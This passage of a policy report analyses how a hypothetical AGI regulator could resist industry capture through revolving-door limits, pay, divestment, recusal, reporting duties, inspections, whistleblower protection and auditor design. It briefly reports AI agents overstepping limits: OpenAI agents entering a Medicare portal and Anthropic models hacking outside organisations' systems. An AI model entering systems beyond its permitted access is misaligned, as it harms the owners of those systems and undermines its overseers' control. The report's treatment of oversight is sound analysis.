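OpenAI also appointed three people in September 2026 to work on policy in the American states, according to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*. One was Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers who had most recently worked for Amazon. Former members of Congress have also taken jobs in the industry. In *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists* (2025), Fang reported that former senator Laphonza Butler was a consultant to OpenAI and that former representative Cheri Bustos had registered to lobby for it.

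None of the officials OpenAI hired in these examples had tested models for a regulator. They are valuable to the company for their political knowledge and contacts, which are more useful for influencing elected politicians than for dealing with a regulator's tests.

Moves like these do not prove that anyone did the developer a favour. Large companies commonly hire from government. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo found that 298 of the companies in the S&P 500 had at least one former official among their directors and executives. To show that Ball's move was part of industry capture, a critic would need evidence that he had shaped policy to favour OpenAI while in government, and that OpenAI had done something to bring this about.

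### What a ban on joining a developer can achieve

The temptation to be lenient depends on how much more the developer pays and how much leniency improves the official's chances of being hired. Suppose a developer would pay an official $800,000 a year more than the authority does, and leniency would raise her chance of a job there by five percentage points. Over the first three years after she leaves, her leniency would be worth an expected 0.05 × $800,000 × 3, or $120,000.

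A cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before taking certain jobs, reduces this amount. If the authority bars her from working for any developer for two years, only the third year counts, and the value of leniency falls to $40,000, assuming she earns her old salary elsewhere while she waits. In general, the value is Δp × W × (T − b), where Δp is the change in her chance of getting the job, W is the yearly pay gap, T is the number of years she considers and b is the length of the ban in years.

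The ban looks less impressive if she thinks further ahead.

| Length of ban | Value of leniency over three years | Value of leniency over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| One year | $80,000 | $360,000 |
| Two years | $40,000 | $320,000 |

A ban also costs honest applicants money. If a candidate has a 30% chance of eventually moving to a developer without doing it any favours, a two-year ban cuts her expected earnings by 0.3 × $800,000 × 2, or $480,000. That is six times the $80,000 by which it reduces the reward for leniency. Candidates who never meant to work for a developer lose nothing, so the ban would favour people committed to public service, but it could drive away many of the best engineers.

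Now suppose that toughness impresses developers, and that finding hidden flaws raises a tester's chance of a job by the same five points. Her diligence is then worth $120,000 to her, and a two-year ban cuts that to $40,000. A ban weakens both the good and the bad incentives that a future job creates, so the authority would do better to impose it on officials who approve releases than on those who look for flaws.

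*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) offers some evidence that officials care about limits on their later employment. Some of these limits apply to American federal employees only if their base salary exceeds a threshold. In payroll data on 22 million employees, salaries cluster just below that threshold, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently forgo higher pay to avoid the limits.

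The same research suggests that the restrictions deter few recruits. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) explains the worry that they might keep talented people out of public service. But *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from Drexel University's LeBow business school, reports that tightening the restrictions would reduce the labour supply to government by only about 0.14%. Removing them all would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs.

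These estimates cover the whole federal workforce, and few federal employees could earn an extra $800,000 elsewhere. The effect on AI specialists might be much larger. Their technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a two-year wait could damage their careers as well as their income.

Most American rules let former officials take a job with a new employer but restrict what they may do in it. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that they may not represent private clients in matters they handled while in office. Cooling-off periods on lobbying last one year for certain senior officials and two years for very senior ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. These periods are meant to let an official's connections lose value while she waits, as the Cato Institute describes for state politicians.

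Such rules still let former officials help their new employers in other ways. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he might still have given them valuable advice behind the scenes. A lobbying ban would matter even less to a machine-learning researcher, because a developer would hire her to do research. In the example above, she could start work at once, and her leniency would still be worth the full $120,000.

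Bank regulation has a stronger model. Lucca and colleagues mention a federal law that imposes a one-year cooling-off period on any compensation, which would rule out research and advice as well as lobbying.

### Paying more

Higher pay reduces the temptation without driving applicants away, but it is expensive. To lower the value of leniency from $120,000 to $40,000 through pay alone, the authority would have to cut the yearly pay gap from $800,000 to about $267,000, a raise of roughly $533,000 per person. For 150 specialists, this would cost about $80 million a year, eight times the appropriation of the American testing centre. Limiting the raise to 20 senior posts would cost a little under $11 million a year.

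Alternatively, the authority could pay officials while they wait out the ban. If five senior people left each year under a two-year ban, about ten would be waiting at any time, and paying each of them the $800,000 difference would cost $8 million a year. This would remove the financial penalty for honest applicants, but taxpayers might find it very strange to pay former officials more than serving ones.

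A legislature may be unwilling to pay either bill. An authority with its own funding, such as a levy on developers, could more easily pay competitive salaries. In this respect, insulating the authority from elected officials could make industry capture less likely.

### Selling shares

Recruits from a developer may own a lot of its stock. An official with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if her decision lowers their value by 5%. Unlike the benefit of a future job, that loss doesn't depend on anyone making her an offer. The authority can remove this conflict by requiring her to sell the shares before she starts.

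The rule would have to cover shares in every developer, because a setback for one can raise the value of the others. It would also need an exception for diversified funds, since almost any broad fund of American shares includes Google and Meta. Selling would be very costly for some recruits, who might have to give up shares they had not fully earned or find a buyer for stock in a private company.

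An official who sells her shares in a developer can still earn new ones later. If she expects to return to OpenAI, she has a reason to care what the company will be worth by then.

### Why stepping aside fails when there are only five firms

Recusal, in which an official steps aside from decisions where she has a conflict of interest, works well in a large industry. An examiner who avoids one bank among thousands can still do almost all of her job. If a regulator oversaw five developers of equal size, an official who had worked for one of them would have to step aside from a fifth of the work, and one who had worked for two would have to step aside from two-fifths.

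Competition between the developers makes these conflicts of interest worse. If the authority delays a Google model, OpenAI may gain customers, so a former OpenAI employee who hopes to return has an interest in Google's case as well as OpenAI's. She could still judge OpenAI's rivals if she stepped aside only from OpenAI's cases, but stepping aside from all five developers' cases would leave her with no work. General rules, such as the level of capability at which testing becomes compulsory, affect all the developers.

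A board might have five members, each hired from a different developer. If members step aside only when their former employer's case comes up, the other four decide the case, and all four used to work for that developer's competitors. If they also step aside from competitors' cases, nobody can vote. The authority needs some decision-makers who have never worked for a developer, even if they know less about the technology and have to ask those who know more.

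Recusal may also come too late. American officials must recuse themselves while they negotiate for a job, but they may already have done favours for possible employers by then. The patent examiners, for example, had been generous to firms that never hired them.

Exit bans have the same problem. Kempf suggests that a targeted ban, covering only firms that an analyst has recently rated, would reduce analysts' effort less than a ban on joining any bank. At an AGI authority, a senior official would probably deal with all five developers within a year or so, and a targeted ban would then bar her from the whole industry. The authority could keep the ban narrow by assigning each tester to a single developer. But the tester would then spend all her time with that company's staff, and she would still have reason to please the other four as possible employers.

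### Short tours and long careers

The authority could hire people for two or three years at a time so that its staff had recent technical knowledge. But they would all need another job soon, and for many the natural employer would be a developer. Someone on leave from a developer, with a guaranteed job to return to, would have the most obvious conflict of interest.

Long careers weaken that incentive, but regulators have found it increasingly hard to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88% of those who started work at American bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. An AGI authority competing with frontier developers for staff would probably struggle even more.

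It could combine the two by using short tours for testers and long appointments for the officials who approve releases. Fixed terms are usually part of insulation, but they do not automatically help here. A five-year term protects the head of the authority from dismissal, but she also knows when she will need another job. A longer term, ending near retirement, would give her less reason to please a future employer.

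The authority can check officials' decisions after they leave, however long their appointments. Kempf could measure analysts' errors because a separate team at Moody's corrected their ratings. A separate team at the authority could likewise retest the models that a departing official had approved in her final year, since the Moody's analysts became less accurate about their future employers in their own final year. This would not disadvantage honest recruits, and if a model failed, the authority could act while it was still on sale. Retesting would be less useful against an official who had protected a developer by never ordering a test.

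## Getting information that the developers do not control

Nobody can retest a model that the authority does not know about, or question a company's decision if the company never disclosed its reasons. Economists have studied several ways such information fails to reach the public. The most suspicious is when officials discover something damaging to a firm and keep it secret.

### When officials have a reason to stay quiet

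The standard analysis is Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper that became a journal article in 1991. It models a monopoly, an agency that monitors it, and a Congress that decides what to pay the firm. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. If they are low, the firm would like Congress to think they are high and pay it more.

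The agency investigates and discovers the truth with probability p. Otherwise, it learns nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can prove what it found but cannot fake a finding, so the only lie it can tell Congress is that it found nothing.

A low-cost firm will therefore want to buy the agency's silence, which is worth Δ to the firm. Favours are worth less to an official than they cost the firm, because a bribe can land both sides in court and most people would rather have $1,000 than $1,000 worth of dinners. If the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, it can offer at most Δ / (1 + λ). The agency will tell Congress the truth if disclosure is worth more to it than that.

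For an AGI authority, the damaging evidence might be a test showing that a new model is dangerous. Suppose the result would delay the launch and cost the developer $500 million. Even if the developer had to spend $1,000 for every $1 of benefit to officials, it could offer them favours worth up to $500,000 to hide the result before spending more than the delay would cost.

Laffont and Tirole consider favours in cash possible but uncommon. They also list future jobs, friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. An authority under attack for holding back American AI might highly value even a few months without such criticism.

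No government is likely to pay its testers half a million dollars for each bad result, but an official who suppresses one also risks her career. Let r be her reward for disclosing a result, π the chance that it comes out anyway if she suppresses it, and L what she would lose if it did. She does better to disclose it if r + πL is greater than kΔ, where Δ is the developer's stake and k is the share of it that reaches her. If kΔ is $500,000 and she has no reward and $2 million to lose, she does better to disclose only if she believes the chance of exposure is above 25%.

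Laffont and Tirole conclude that the authority should respond to this danger by reducing what the interest groups have at stake. The authority could, for instance, let the developer supply a few vetted customers while fixing the flaw. If this cut the cost of a bad result to $100 million, the temptation would drop to $100,000, and a 5% chance of exposure would outweigh it. But a dangerous model would reach some users sooner.

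Telling more officials about the flaw would have a similar effect without weakening the rule. If five of them had proof, the developer could offer each only $100,000, and any one of them could still reveal the flaw.

All of this works only if someone above the agency wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole assume a Congress that cares only about social welfare, and admit that this is an oversimplification. If the president wanted a launch as much as the developer did, an official who disclosed a bad result might lose her job. Insulating the agency from the president would protect her, but it could also leave nobody able to reward her for honesty or punish her for silence.

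### When the developer's version is cheaper

An agency can pass on a firm's version of the facts without receiving any favour. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, describe a regulator that is paid to supply information to politicians who cannot judge its quality. The regulator can pay to produce its own study or accept a less accurate one from the firm for free. If it passes on the firm's study, it saves money, the firm benefits from the inaccuracy, and the politicians receive the report they expected.

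The loss of accuracy can matter a great deal. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous ability. The authority's own test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the ability is there, and the developer's test is right 70% of the time.

| Whose test | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes | Chance that a model is dangerous after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's | 1.2% | 50% |
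| The developer's | 4.5% | 21% |

A model that passes the developer's test is almost four times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes the authority's test. Anyone who saw only the word "passed" in a report to ministers could not tell which test was meant.

Agrell and Gautier describe two regulators that relied on material from industry. The American workplace safety agency relied on an estimate by industry consultants that a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride would cost about $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the government asked the energy regulator to set rules for the quality of electricity supply, and in 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme that the industry association had written. When parliament asked again for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and payments in the industry's scheme.

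These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, since a regulator might adopt an industry standard because it is good. The Swedish case does suggest that industry work can be hard to get rid of once a regulator has borrowed it, because the industry's first draft shaped even the version meant to replace it.

More money would solve the problem only if the authority spent it on better information. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the regulator already receives enough to pay for its own study but keeps the money instead. The legislature would have to reward accuracy, for example by comparing the authority's past findings with what AI models later did.

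Complexity gives the authority another reason to defer to developers. Suppose it suspects that a developer's proposed safety limit is slightly too loose but cannot predict what a tighter one would do. A bad guess could ruin a useful product or miss the danger, so accepting the developer's limit may be sensible. McCarty studied this kind of dependence in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), which starts from the debate over financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks and their opponents wanted the government to stay out, but the Dodd-Frank law mostly followed those who wanted stronger regulatory agencies.

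McCarty developed the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), using a model in which the agency can learn about its field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

Appointing a tougher agency does not necessarily help. McCarty finds that a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use the results against it. A developer might similarly stop looking for dangerous abilities if every discovery led to a delay. Wallach's review of McCarty's chapter, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the firm's advantage "expertise rents", and a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry.

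Wallach doubts McCarty's assumptions that an agency could find out the effects of a rule if it spent enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they might do to society. The second assumption seems especially doubtful for AI, where developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. If it is wrong, deferring to the developer is a worse choice than McCarty's analysis implies, because the authority would give up some independence in return for knowledge that the developer does not have.

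### Too many documents

A developer can also get the outcome it wants by giving the regulator too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how companies and other groups can gain control of American rulemaking by sending agencies large volumes of letters, memos, comments and petitions. The law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, and nothing requires the senders to keep them short or clear.

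Groups with less money drop out because they cannot keep up with the volume of documents. The agency then hears mainly from the best-funded side, which is also the side most likely to sue it. Someone who reads 40 technical pages an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read a 10,000-page submission, whether they work for the agency or a small charity.

Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it or when nobody intends it. The unintended version would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but the authority would still need protection from it. The authority could cap the length of submissions, require a plain summary with every technical file, and pay for experts to represent groups that cannot afford their own. Wagner also proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken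 part, and that agencies be able to write the first draft of a rule without pressure from interest groups.

### What public comments on AI rules contain

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They examined 40 dockets (files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten federal agencies. The dockets had received 13,698 comments. After removing very short comments, near-identical campaign letters and files they could not analyse, they had 2,664 left.

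They then used AI models to extract each comment's citations, checked samples by hand, and compared six types of commenter. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and only individuals cited fewer. One would expect the opposite if companies were capturing regulators by supplying technical material that nobody else could match.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
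|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Many trade associations speak for companies, so a company may leave the legal argument to its association and look less prepared than it is.

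About half of the business comments cited the organisation's own work, a share not reliably different from that of the other groups. Self-citation came disproportionately from a few organisations of several kinds. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of it, and only ten of them were businesses.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control through information. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices before a regulator, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data do not fully justify these labels, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, and a group that cites many sources can still choose only the ones that suit it.

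The study is also a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears. Wagner worries about volume, but the main comparisons hold comment length constant, so they would not show whether companies wrote much longer comments than everyone else. It also excludes attached reports and other supplementary files, where a company might put most of its technical material. And "business" means any company that commented, so the figures provide little evidence about OpenAI or Google in particular.

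Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, partly because many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some of it found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but in a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

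Private meetings, phone calls and lobbying are also missing from the dockets. A developer that can brief a minister privately has less need to cite anything in a public comment. The results are therefore good evidence about public comments, but they give a regulator little reassurance about other channels.

### What a regulator can learn today

Regulators already have several sources of information about frontier models. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. They also voluntarily let public bodies test some models, and they report some incidents. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself.

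| Source | What it can show | Who controls it | What can stay inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Selected test results and safeguards | The developer | Tests it left out, and models it uses only internally |
| Voluntary testing | How a model behaves in the public body's own tests | The developer decides on access | Training methods, and how managers used the results |
| Incident report | What went wrong, once the developer has noticed | Mostly the developer | Incidents that it missed or chose not to report |
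| EU request | The documents and data that the Commission asks for | The Commission | Anything nobody wrote down or the Commission did not think to request |

The European power is the strongest of these because a developer cannot simply refuse. But the Commission still has to know what to ask for. A request for "all tests of hacking ability" would not cover a worrying conversation between two engineers, and might produce far more documents than the Commission could read.

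The Medicare case of 2026 shows how much can depend on a developer reporting on itself. In June, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after the company knew.

These dates show two different gaps in what the government could know. If OpenAI found out in August, it could not have reported the access for at least a month, however honest it was. After that, OpenAI largely controlled when to report it. The dates do not show that OpenAI meant to hide anything, since it may have needed time to establish what had happened.

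### Choosing between the remedies

A duty to report would have narrowed only the second gap. Under a hypothetical 72-hour rule, the government would have heard about the Medicare access within three days of OpenAI's discovery, but the 72 hours would not have started in June. Such a rule could even make matters worse if it led developers to stop looking for incidents, as McCarty's analysis suggests it might. The authority should therefore also require developers to keep records of what their agents do on outside systems and to review those records on a fixed schedule. It should punish a late report more heavily than a prompt, honest one about the same incident.

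Inspectors can look for what a developer has not reported. They need the power to read and copy internal files and to interview staff without a manager in the room. How well this deters concealment depends on the penalty and the chance of discovery. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If hiding a test result would avoid a delay that would cost $500 million, and this fine was the only risk, hiding it would pay unless the chance of discovery was above 83%.

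Suppose three of the developer's files mention the hidden result. Inspectors who read a random half of the files have an 87.5% chance of finding at least one of the three, which is just enough. If the developer doubles the number of files without adding any that mention the result, the inspectors can read only a quarter of them, and the chance falls to 58%. The flood of paper that Wagner describes can therefore undermine an inspection as well as a public consultation.

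A tip about where to look would help a regulator much more than extra inspectors would, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers. Employees may know why a manager overruled a safety team, which no outside test could reveal. But protecting an employee from dismissal does not protect the value of her shares, which may far exceed her salary. A reward might have to cover that loss, and even 1% of a $600 million fine would be $6 million.

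The authority's own staff need the same protection, and extending it to them would cost very little. An official tempted to suppress a damaging test would be more likely to be exposed if a colleague could safely go to the legislature.

The authority's own tests, on computers it controls, can reveal dangers that the developer has missed, whereas inspections and reports can only uncover what somebody at the company already knows or has recorded. But tests are expensive, and they cannot show how managers made a decision. The authority would also have to confirm that the version it tested was the one on sale. In the Medicare case, a test might have revealed in advance that the agents tended to enter systems they should have left alone, but it would not have revealed the actual access.

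Others may also hold useful evidence. Medicare's own computer records might in principle have shown the access in June, so requiring victims of AI incidents to report them would give the authority a second source. Rival developers may volunteer information about each other. Outside auditors who do not depend on the developer for their fees can also help, because they can inspect more files than a small authority could.

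If its budget is small, the authority should begin with protected whistleblowing and a narrow duty to report serious incidents, because neither requires many staff. It should then add its own tests for the AI abilities that could do the most damage. Inspections are most useful once the authority has some idea of what to look for.

These powers are little use if a politician can prevent the authority from using them. In *U.S. Agency Experts in Shackles*, McGarity and Wagner (2023) found numerous constraints on American agencies' experts, many of them invisible, that undermine the agencies' ability to do what the law requires, including constraints from courts as well as the political branches. Insulating the authority from politicians would probably make industry capture less likely, since a developer could not stop an inspection by complaining to a minister, although a court could still stop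 it.

If the authority publishes its reasons, outsiders can check how it used its information. For each release, it could state which tests it relied on, who ran them, what it asked for and did not get, and why it decided as it did. Readers could then see when "the authority's findings" came from the developer, which is the kind of borrowing that Agrell and Gautier describe. The authority would also find it harder to protect a developer by never ordering a test.

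American practice has been less open. When the Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing, outsiders lost a way to check its work. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that a new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, but that many of its details remained confidential.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same. The authority could publish its reasons without the technical details and give the complete version to a legislative committee with security clearance. If a developer asked the authority to withhold anything else, it could publish the request.

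## Using outside auditors who are not beholden to the developers

A government that cannot hire enough experts can require developers to hire private outside auditors to check their safety practices. These auditors can pay experts more than a ministry can, and several governments can rely on the same ones. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose about their models.

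Outside auditors can be captured too, because they recruit from the same small pool of people as the regulator and may depend on the developer for their fees. Although bribing an official is illegal, a developer can legally choose an auditor it expects to be lenient and drop one that proves strict. Auditors can also be tempted by the prospect of a future job with the developer, as the credit-rating analysts showed.

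### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the environmental regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated some of the readings at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

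The other factories kept the old system, which turned out to be largely corrupt. Their auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution between factories.

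The same factories got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but it was not assigned separately, so comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of its effect. The safest conclusion is that the package works as a whole. There is also some reason to keep the package together, because random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the factory but does not give a lazy auditor a reason to measure carefully.

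The size of the improvement may not carry over to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit, so an engineer with the right instrument could settle whether a report was false, but two competent testers can honestly disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories. If three auditors served five AI developers, random assignment would offer much less protection, since each developer would soon know all three. Auditors' tendency to tell paying clients what they want to hear probably carries over to AI better than the Gujarat reforms do.

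### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

American legislators produced several audit schemes in 2026, and in the main ones the developer still chooses the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did.

The most ambitious proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed their own published safety plans. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licences and could revoke them.

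Illinois already has a law requiring yearly audits, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The law applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and the audits start in 2028.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will designate qualified auditors, but developers don't have to use them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling certain AI audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

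The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses it | Who can remove it |
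|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, continuous assessment | Developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer, or the Under Secretary by revoking the licence |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay | State agency designates it | Developer, or the agency by ending the designation |
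| California AB 1405 | Not a matter for the register | Not a matter for the register | State agency registers it | Agency can strike it off the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| White House accord | Developer | Unsettled | No licence reported | Unsettled |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Unsettled | Nobody | Unsettled |

The Illinois law, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit provisions all forbid developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result. This rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but the Gujarat factories did not need one, because auditors who wanted to keep their clients knew what to report. Like the system that failed in Gujarat, these provisions do not stop a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

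The FRONTIER Act has some protections that the others lack. The licensed auditor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check the findings, though no rule sets how often. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry. The summary also lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override.

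Developers can also influence an audit scheme while officials are writing it. The NYU Stern centre reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from its AI law after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. In California, the working groups that advise on the criteria for auditors must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may well know most about what a good audit looks like, but they would be helping to decide who can audit their employers.

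### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. An evaluator inside the company could watch managers' decisions as well as test models. But the developer decides whom to let in and, unless a contract or law prevents it, when they must leave.

Employees must also feel free to talk to the evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would learn much less from them, whatever the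 reason for the dismissals.

Anthropic chose METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do, for an early test of outside access. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which is hostile to both organisations, describes an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems.

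David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". However, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought its leaders' fears about AI were sincere.

Some of METR's ties to developers are easy to confirm. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros* notes that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI. These careers are unsurprising in such a small field, and they also tie METR to Anthropic's rivals.

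METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or their employees. In August it reported raising $71 million from donors in six months. That is seven times the yearly appropriation of the American government's testing centre, though donors may pay some of it over several years. The funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

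Critics of METR argue that some of this money comes indirectly from Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* recounts a claim by the Substack author Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares belonging to the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation.

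The sums are large enough to matter if Bass is right. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a damaging METR report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, a holding of that size would lose about $390 million, more than five times what METR raised in those six months. The donor would therefore have a financial reason to want favorable reports, but Protos reports no evidence that anybody acted on it.

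METR's rule, as El Destape describes it, covers money from developers and their staff. A stricter rule would also cover donors who own a large stake in a developer. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of its budget comes from such donors, since a small share would give them little leverage.

METR depends on the developers for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta let it use their models and give it free tokens (the units in which developers measure and charge for use), and any of them could stop. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors a legal right of access.

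METR's findings also do not show whether it is independent of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low. An independent evaluator might have done that, but so might a friendly one that wanted to look independent. Someone without ties to Anthropic would have to repeat METR's work to tell which.

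### Whether auditors should compete

A government could license several competing auditors rather than rely on one that might be captured. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed something like this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

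Competition among auditors would prevent any single body from holding all the power and give auditors a reason to invent better tests. But a developer free to leave a slow or incompetent auditor could just as easily leave a strict one.

Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that must accept the first auditor's answer gets a dangerous model through 20% of the time. If it can quietly try three auditors, the chance that at least one passes the model is 49%, and with five it is 67%. Auditors who use similar tests would make similar mistakes, so the 49% and 67% figures are probably too high. A regulator could prevent most of this shopping for a lenient auditor by requiring developers to report every audit they start, including those they abandon.

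A developer could also shop for a lenient auditor without commissioning any audits first. The FRONTIER Act would let each auditor applying for a licence propose its own tests and methods. A developer that learned about these methods could choose the auditor with the mildest ones before that auditor had examined any models.

The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent to leniency when there are only a few clients. Suppose an auditor will lose a client if it reports honestly, and will lose its licence if it is caught lying. If it has n equally valuable clients, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 1/n. That threshold is 20% for an auditor with five developers as clients and 50% for an auditor with two. The threat doesn't deter an auditor with one client, because losing the licence costs it no more than losing the client. Five auditors competing for five developers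 could easily end up with one each.

The threat to auditors would be stronger if they could also be fined, or if their business outside AI also depended on the licence. Assigning auditors centrally would help more, because an auditor would then not risk losing a client by being honest.

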